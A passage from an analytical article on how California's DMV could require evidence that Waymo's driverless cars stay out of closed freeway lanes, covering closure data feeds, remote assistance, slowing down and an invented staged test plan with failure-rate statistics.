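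Waymo has presumably already certified something very similar, since every permit applicant must certify that its system "is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations" in line with traffic law. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars actually do this, which is a real improvement over certifying only their design.

"Detect and respond" is a weak standard if the DMV applies it literally. A car that recognises a closure, slows to 35 mph and drives into the closed lane has detected the closure and responded to it. The condition would be much clearer if it required the car to stay out of the closed lane without stopping needlessly in the open one.

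The DMV also hasn't specified how much evidence Waymo must submit, so Waymo could submit 50 simulated closures or 3,000 real ones. Nor has the DMV said how many kinds of closure the evidence must cover, what failure rate it would tolerate, or whether anyone outside Waymo must run the tests. It is unclear whether the cars must handle closures themselves or whether Waymo may keep them away from closures. The phrase "other roadway situations" is also vague.

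The regulations define when the DMV can impose an immediate restriction, but not what evidence is enough to lift it. An immediate restriction requires an "imminent hazard", defined as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied.

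With a fixed threshold, Waymo might build software to pass that test, and the DMV may not yet know what the right test is. Both problems would be smaller if the DMV published the failure definition and the required bound but kept the layouts secret.

The DMV cited only two incidents, which its spokesman dated to 5 and 6 November (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). If those dates are right, a fix for the two incidents might not cover the three entries of 9 November.

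The ban also makes the evidence harder to collect. It covers driverless testing, so Waymo has to gather data on California's freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who sees the car drifting towards the cones will take over. Somebody must then work out whether the car would have entered the lane, usually by replaying the moment in simulation. If Waymo's own staff make that judgment, they can classify a failure as a cautious takeover even when they are acting honestly.

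### Keeping cars away from closures

A developer can reduce the testing it needs by routing its cars around most lane closures. Suppose the target is fewer than one entry into a closed lane per 2,000 closures. Testing the car at closures would require about 6,000 trials without a failure to show this. If the company can route its cars around 95 per cent of closures, the car needs to fail at fewer than 1 per cent of the rest, which takes 299 trials without a failure to show. Checking the routing takes another 59 closures, all successfully avoided. If each claim is established with 95 per cent confidence, confidence that both are true is at least 90 per cent.

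That is far less testing, but the 299 trials have to resemble the closures that routing fails to avoid, which are emergency closures, crews that start early and patrol cars parked across a lane. A developer that runs its trials at tidy, scheduled tapers is testing closures its cars no longer meet. Routing also leaves the developer with fewer recordings of closures to learn from.

Stored maps go out of date, so live data should help. The US Department of Transportation has developed the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format in which road agencies publish data about their work zones. A record can include the start and end of the closure, the lanes affected and whether workers are present. It can also mark a position or time as verified or estimated, so a car could allow a wide margin around an estimated start point.

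Even with the format, people may enter closures late or not at all. If a crew sets out cones at 9:40 p.m. and the feed shows the closure from 10, the official record wrongly lists the lane as open for twenty minutes. Software that has learned to rely on the feed may then do worse than software that never had one. The safer design uses the feed only to add closures, so that a missing record never counts as evidence that a lane is open. Wrong records can also disrupt traffic, because a closure that ended yesterday but is still in the feed can send hundreds of cars onto residential streets.

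Pennsylvania has tried changing the work zone itself. With a federal grant awarded in 2019, the state's transport department worked with Penn State, Carnegie Mellon and the coatings company PPG on equipment that broadcasts its position, coatings that sensors detect more easily, and detailed maps of the site. The programme was designed to move from simulation to a test track and then to live roads, which is the right order for finding problems before workers are nearby. Good results would apply only to work zones with that equipment, which a crew clearing up after a crash won't have. A car that has come to depend on cones that broadcast their position could also be worse at handling ordinary ones.

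California's official no-entry zones cover some closures that are not on a schedule. An emergency official sends a message identifying an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This rule took effect in July 2026, and police could in principle have used it for a freeway crash.

The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure, and a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in that time. The definition covers only emergencies, meaning sudden and unexpected events, so it excludes routine roadworks. An official may identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates, but none of these clearly specifies the two right-hand lanes of one carriageway. A traffic break moves with the patrol cars, so a fixed zone would soon be in the wrong place. If many cars leave an area together, they may block the streets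 that fire engines need.

### Asking for help and slowing down

Remote assistants have very little time to help on a freeway, where a car passes a taper in about eight seconds. California's rules require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, which is useful to a firefighter standing beside a stopped car, but a car at 65 mph would travel 2,860 feet in that time. The car would have to request help with a closure at the advance-warning signs, or slow down while it waited.

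Agents also make mistakes, as one did with the Austin school bus, and many cars may need their help at once. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Waymo said at the time that a surge of requests had delayed its responses. A large freeway closure could cause a similar but smaller surge, so a developer that relies on agents needs to test them under heavy load. California's definition of a safety case includes average and maximum communication delays and the tests showing that the service can cope with them.

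Slowing down is a good precaution because it requires less certainty than changing lanes. A car that slows from 65 to 35 mph loses 71 per cent of its kinetic energy, which would make any collision with a worker or machine less severe. Slowing also gives the software more time to count cones. Waymo included slowing down in its June remedy.

However, slowing is sometimes not enough, as with the Waymo that slowed for a flooded road and still drove in. A car also has to stay out of a closed lane, even at low speed. Stopping can be dangerous too, because a stationary car in a live freeway lane may be hit from behind, and work zones often have no shoulder to pull onto. A developer that makes its software more cautious should count needless stops as carefully as it counts entries into closed lanes and flooded roads.

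### An illustrative test plan for a cone fix

The following plan is an invented example of how a developer could test a software fix for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. No regulator requires it, and the numbers would change with the fleet.

The developer starts by defining failure. A run fails if any part of the car crosses the line between neighbouring cones into the closed lane, or if the car stops for more than ten seconds in an open lane with clear road ahead. Testers log the two kinds of failure separately. If a remote agent's advice kept the car out of the closed lane, they record the run as a success for the service but a failure for the software.

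An outside laboratory picks 473 closures at random from road agency and police records for the roads where the cars will drive, so common types of closure appear more often. It rebuilds them on a track and keeps them secret from the developer, which can practise on a separate set. The car drives through each closure once. If it fails no more than once in total, the developer can claim a failure probability below 1 per cent.

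The laboratory then takes the 40 layouts where the car passed with the least room to spare and runs each nine more times. These runs are meant to catch intermittent faults and don't count towards the bound. If the car fails one time in five at a layout, nine runs have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The laboratory also tests the car on another 50 layouts, with missing cones, parked patrol cars and workers in unexpected places, to find dangerous failures that a random draw might miss. The developer has to find the cause of every failure before going on. If it changes the software, the laboratory draws a new secret set, because the developer can now practise on the old layouts.

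At 20 minutes to set up a layout and five minutes a run, this takes about seven weeks on one track.

The next stage is supervised driving, in which sixty cars with specialists at the wheel each pass five freeway closures a night, for a total of 300 encounters. If there are 30 closures, each gets ten visits a night, and the results of those visits are correlated. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate takes about 16,500 encounters without a failure instead of 2,995. This requires eight weeks of driving, provided the closures change from night to night. Every takeover near a closure counts as a failure unless the outside laboratory replays it and decides otherwise.

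The developer then releases the software in stages. Suppose the whole fleet would meet 100 closed freeway lanes a day.

| Stage | Encounters | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Track, secret layouts | 473 | At most one failure, with its cause found |
| Supervised freeway driving | About 16,500 | No failures |
| Driverless, a tenth of the fleet | 1,000 over 100 days | No entries into closed lanes |
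| Driverless, whole fleet | 100 a day | Continues under the stopping rule |

The hundred days with a tenth of the fleet are a check on the earlier results. If the true failure probability is one in 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one car enters a closed lane in that time. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent.

The stopping rule has to be in writing before the first driverless trip. If even one car enters a closed lane, every car comes off the freeways within the hour, so that others don't follow it into the same closure, as may have happened on 18 May. The cars return to supervised driving until the developer has found the cause and the laboratory has tested the correction on new layouts. This rule will sometimes suspend driverless trips even though the cars perform well. At one failure in 10,000, the full fleet would trigger it about every hundred days.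 The developer could reasonably propose a looser rule once it had a year of results, but it shouldn't loosen the rule in the week after an entry.

The plan would take about seven months to return the full fleet to service, whereas Waymo began installing its June remedy four weeks after its halt in May. The delay would be expensive, and passengers would spend those months on slower routes or in cars with human drivers. But California's DMV could already impose most of the stages, because it has the power to limit a fleet's size, roads and hours and to require a test driver in the car.

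Each month the developer publishes its counts for each software version. A hypothetical report for one version might list 2,900 encounters with closed freeway lanes at 410 sites, no entries into those lanes, six needless stops, 38 requests for remote help, and 1,200 trips rerouted around known closures. The number of sites shows how often the encounters were repeats at the same site, and the number of rerouted trips shows how much of the good record came from avoiding closures.
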